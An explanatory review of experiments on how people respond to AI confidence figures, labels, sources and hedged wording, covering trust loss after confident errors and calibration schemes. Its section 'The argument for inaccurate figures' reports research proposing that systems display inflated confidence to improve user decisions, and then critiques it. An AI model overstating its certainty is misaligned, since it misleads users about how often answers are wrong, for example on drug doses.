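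In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI system's advice with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and decided whether to change their answer. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles.

On eight puzzles the labels were helpful, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles the labels were misleading, and accuracy rose by only two points.

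The table shows how people responded when the advice contradicted what they should have done. Each number is the odds of the harmful response divided by the odds of the helpful one, so a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| Confidence shown | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
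| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence made people more willing to accept wrong advice, but most who started with the right answer still kept it. Low confidence had a stronger effect, since most people who started with a wrong answer rejected advice that would have corrected it. In a pilot study, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles, so ignoring good advice was likely to leave them with a wrong answer. Developers who make a system underconfident to be safe should expect users to reject some correct advice.

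Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, which is closer to perfect discrimination than to calibration. They therefore compare labels that always help and labels that always mislead, a wider gap than users would normally find between two real systems. The experiment had no condition without labels, so it can't show how much helpful labels improve on having no labels. The helpful and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, which may account for part of the difference in results.

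### After a confident error

One confident error probably does little lasting damage to trust, but several in a row can. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated system's answer was right or wrong. They saw the system's confidence before each of 60 bets and learned the result afterwards. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

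After ten ordinary rounds, one group saw the system give five wrong answers with high confidence. From then on, its members bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They judged the system's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%, and earned 4.0 cents a round instead of 5.2. Seeing five right answers with low confidence also reduced earnings, to 4.2 cents a round.

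Bets fell by about 0.5 cents with one confident error, which could have been chance, by 0.8 cents with three and by 1.4 cents with five. In another version, where the errors affected only mathematics or only trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. This supports blocking untested figures, since bad figures on one subject can make people distrust good figures on another.

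The experiment gave people unusually good reason to stop trusting high figures. In ordinary rounds, right answers had figures between 45% and 85%, while the confident errors had figures between 70% and 100%, so every figure above 85% was on a wrong answer. A calibrated system would almost never behave this way. If its answers labelled 95% are independent, the chance that five in a row are all wrong is about three in ten million.

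Warren and colleagues' experiment is a partial follow-up with a much larger sample. Learning that the answer was wrong lowered trust by 1.4 points on the five-point scale. But each participant saw only one answer, so the result doesn't show how long the loss lasts or whether accurate figures can repair it.

### Confidence without a figure

People form an impression of how sure a system is even when they aren't shown a figure. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on this, each with 52 to 113 participants. In the first, people watched another person or a robot choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then guessed the chooser's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

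Participants rated faster choices as more confident. They also gave higher ratings to easier choices, provided the choice was right. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 and the person's at 45.7, although the researchers had generated both sets of choices in the same way. The difference also appeared when the task was to pick the country with the larger or smaller population, but it wasn't significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

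Prior beliefs seem to cause much of this. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. Both then got 65% right, but participants still thought the first was more confident.

These were simple choices, and a chatbot's written answer gives readers many other cues. But if people interpret a chatbot's speed in the same way, they could be badly misled. A reply may arrive quickly because few people are using the service, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

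An AI model's answer can also make people more confident in themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which the model's advice was wrong. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, according to IBM Think. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time and those with access to AI 9.2%.

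Despite this, people with access to AI were nearly twice as confident, according to the paper's abstract. Capraro told IBM Think that confidence rose by a factor of 2.5, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Unrequested advice had much the same effect. Paying people for right answers and penalizing wrong ones helped somewhat, raising the share of questions they declined from 3% to 8% and accuracy from 9% to 16%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

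It makes sense to rely on a system that is usually right, and participants had little reason to suspect that this one was bad at film trivia, so the experiments don't show that people trust AI too much in general. A low confidence figure could help in such a case, but the experiments didn't test one.

A study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, summarized by UC Irvine (2025), found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who relied more on AI advice ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves, but those who used the advice missed key information because they didn't check the advice thoroughly. These findings weaken the case for giving no figure by default, because an answer without a figure can still seem more certain than it should.

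### The argument for inaccurate figures

Some researchers argue that a deliberately inaccurate figure can lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to AI advice. They then adjusted the displayed confidence to improve people's decisions, which made the system seem more confident than it was. In four tasks involving images, text and tables, with hundreds of participants, people's final answers became more accurate and more confident.

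People often seem to ignore good advice when it comes with a moderate confidence figure. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI counterintuitively enhances human decision making and performance* reports that participants changed their answers far more often when the system's confidence was between 80% and 90%.

Suppose a user is right 60% of the time alone, the system is right 75% of the time, and the user follows its advice only when its stated confidence is at least 80%. If the system accurately states 75%, the user ignores the advice and is still right 60% of the time. If it overstates its confidence as 85%, the user follows the advice and is right 75% of the time.

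The inflated figure helps users choose between two answers but misleads them about whether to double-check. They expect 15 errors in 100 answers and get 25, which could matter a great deal if the answers are drug doses. Users may also learn to discount the figures. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the 2022 study didn't examine effects over time. Fregosi and colleagues warn that inflated confidence could do more harm in demanding or high-stakes decisions.

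The argument also depends on people giving AI advice too little weight. With chatbots they may often give it too much, as in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, and inflated confidence would then make the problem worse. It would be more honest to show 75% and add that people working alone are right 60% of the time. This would give users a reason to follow the advice without showing them a false figure, although someone would have to test whether they do follow it.

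### When accurate figures aren't enough

Calibration alone may not be enough for good decisions, even if users are perfectly rational, because users have knowledge of their own that a calibrated figure doesn't take into account. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) make this argument in *Human-aligned calibration for AI-Assisted decision making*.

Suppose a user disputes some of a system's answers:

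| Label | Disputed answers | Undisputed answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 of 10 right | 90 of 90 right | 95 of 100 right |
| 80% | 24 of 40 right | 56 of 60 right | 80 of 100 right |

Both labels are perfectly calibrated. But when the user disagrees with the system, answers labelled 80% are right 60% of the time, while answers labelled 95% are right only 50% of the time. In these cases the user should trust the answer with the lower figure more, which hardly anyone would work out from experience.

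Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the figures separately for different levels of the user's own confidence. In the example, the software would show 50% for a disputed answer with the first label and 60% for one with the second. It would have to ask users for their own answer, and how sure they are, before showing the system's answer. That might suit a doctor reading a scan, but it would annoy someone asking when a bridge opened. Many users also have no answer of their own to compare.

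This argument doesn't support deliberately inflating figures, because the adjusted figures are still accurate. They are also more specific, and to produce them a developer would need marked answers for every combination of the system's confidence and the user's.

### Numbers, words, categories and sources

Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) describes earlier workshops in which participants asked for either percentages or ratings such as high, medium and low.

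In Warren and colleagues' experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust. Lower trust may have been appropriate, because many of the answers were wrong. A better way to compare formats is by how much ratings differ between high and low confidence in each one. For perceived accuracy, that gap did not vary significantly between percentages, labels, bubbles and sentences, so the experiment gives little reason to choose one format over another.

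Categories are easier to read, but someone has to decide where each begins. Fregosi and colleagues note that some studies treat 75% as high confidence and others as medium. A "high" label can also cover both 90% and 99%, as a phrase can.

Expressing uncertainty in words can make people more cautious. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced their confidence in the system and their tendency to agree with it. However, Warren and colleagues point out that reactions depended heavily on the exact wording.

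Sources differ from the other formats because users can check them. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often looked for information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

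However, many people don't open the sources. One interviewee said she probably wouldn't if she were in a rush. Warren and colleagues summarize earlier research which found that sources made people more confident in their answers, and that people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the system. A link can therefore increase trust without anyone reading the page. Interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the answer, which would at least make checking quicker.

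Another option is to mark or remove the doubtful parts of an answer. In one earlier study, highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject right ones. *Hide or Highlight*, by Do and Geyer, compared four ways of handling doubtful content, and Warren and colleagues cite their work as evidence that removing false statements can increase trust. The extra trust is deserved only if what remains is more accurate.

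None of these experiments was designed to compare 95% with 99%, so it is unclear whether people treat the two differently. A developer could find out whether tested figures help by showing them to a random half of users and showing no figures to the rest, then having experts mark a sample of answers from both groups. If the figures help, users who see them should double-check a larger share of the wrong answers without spending more time on the right ones.
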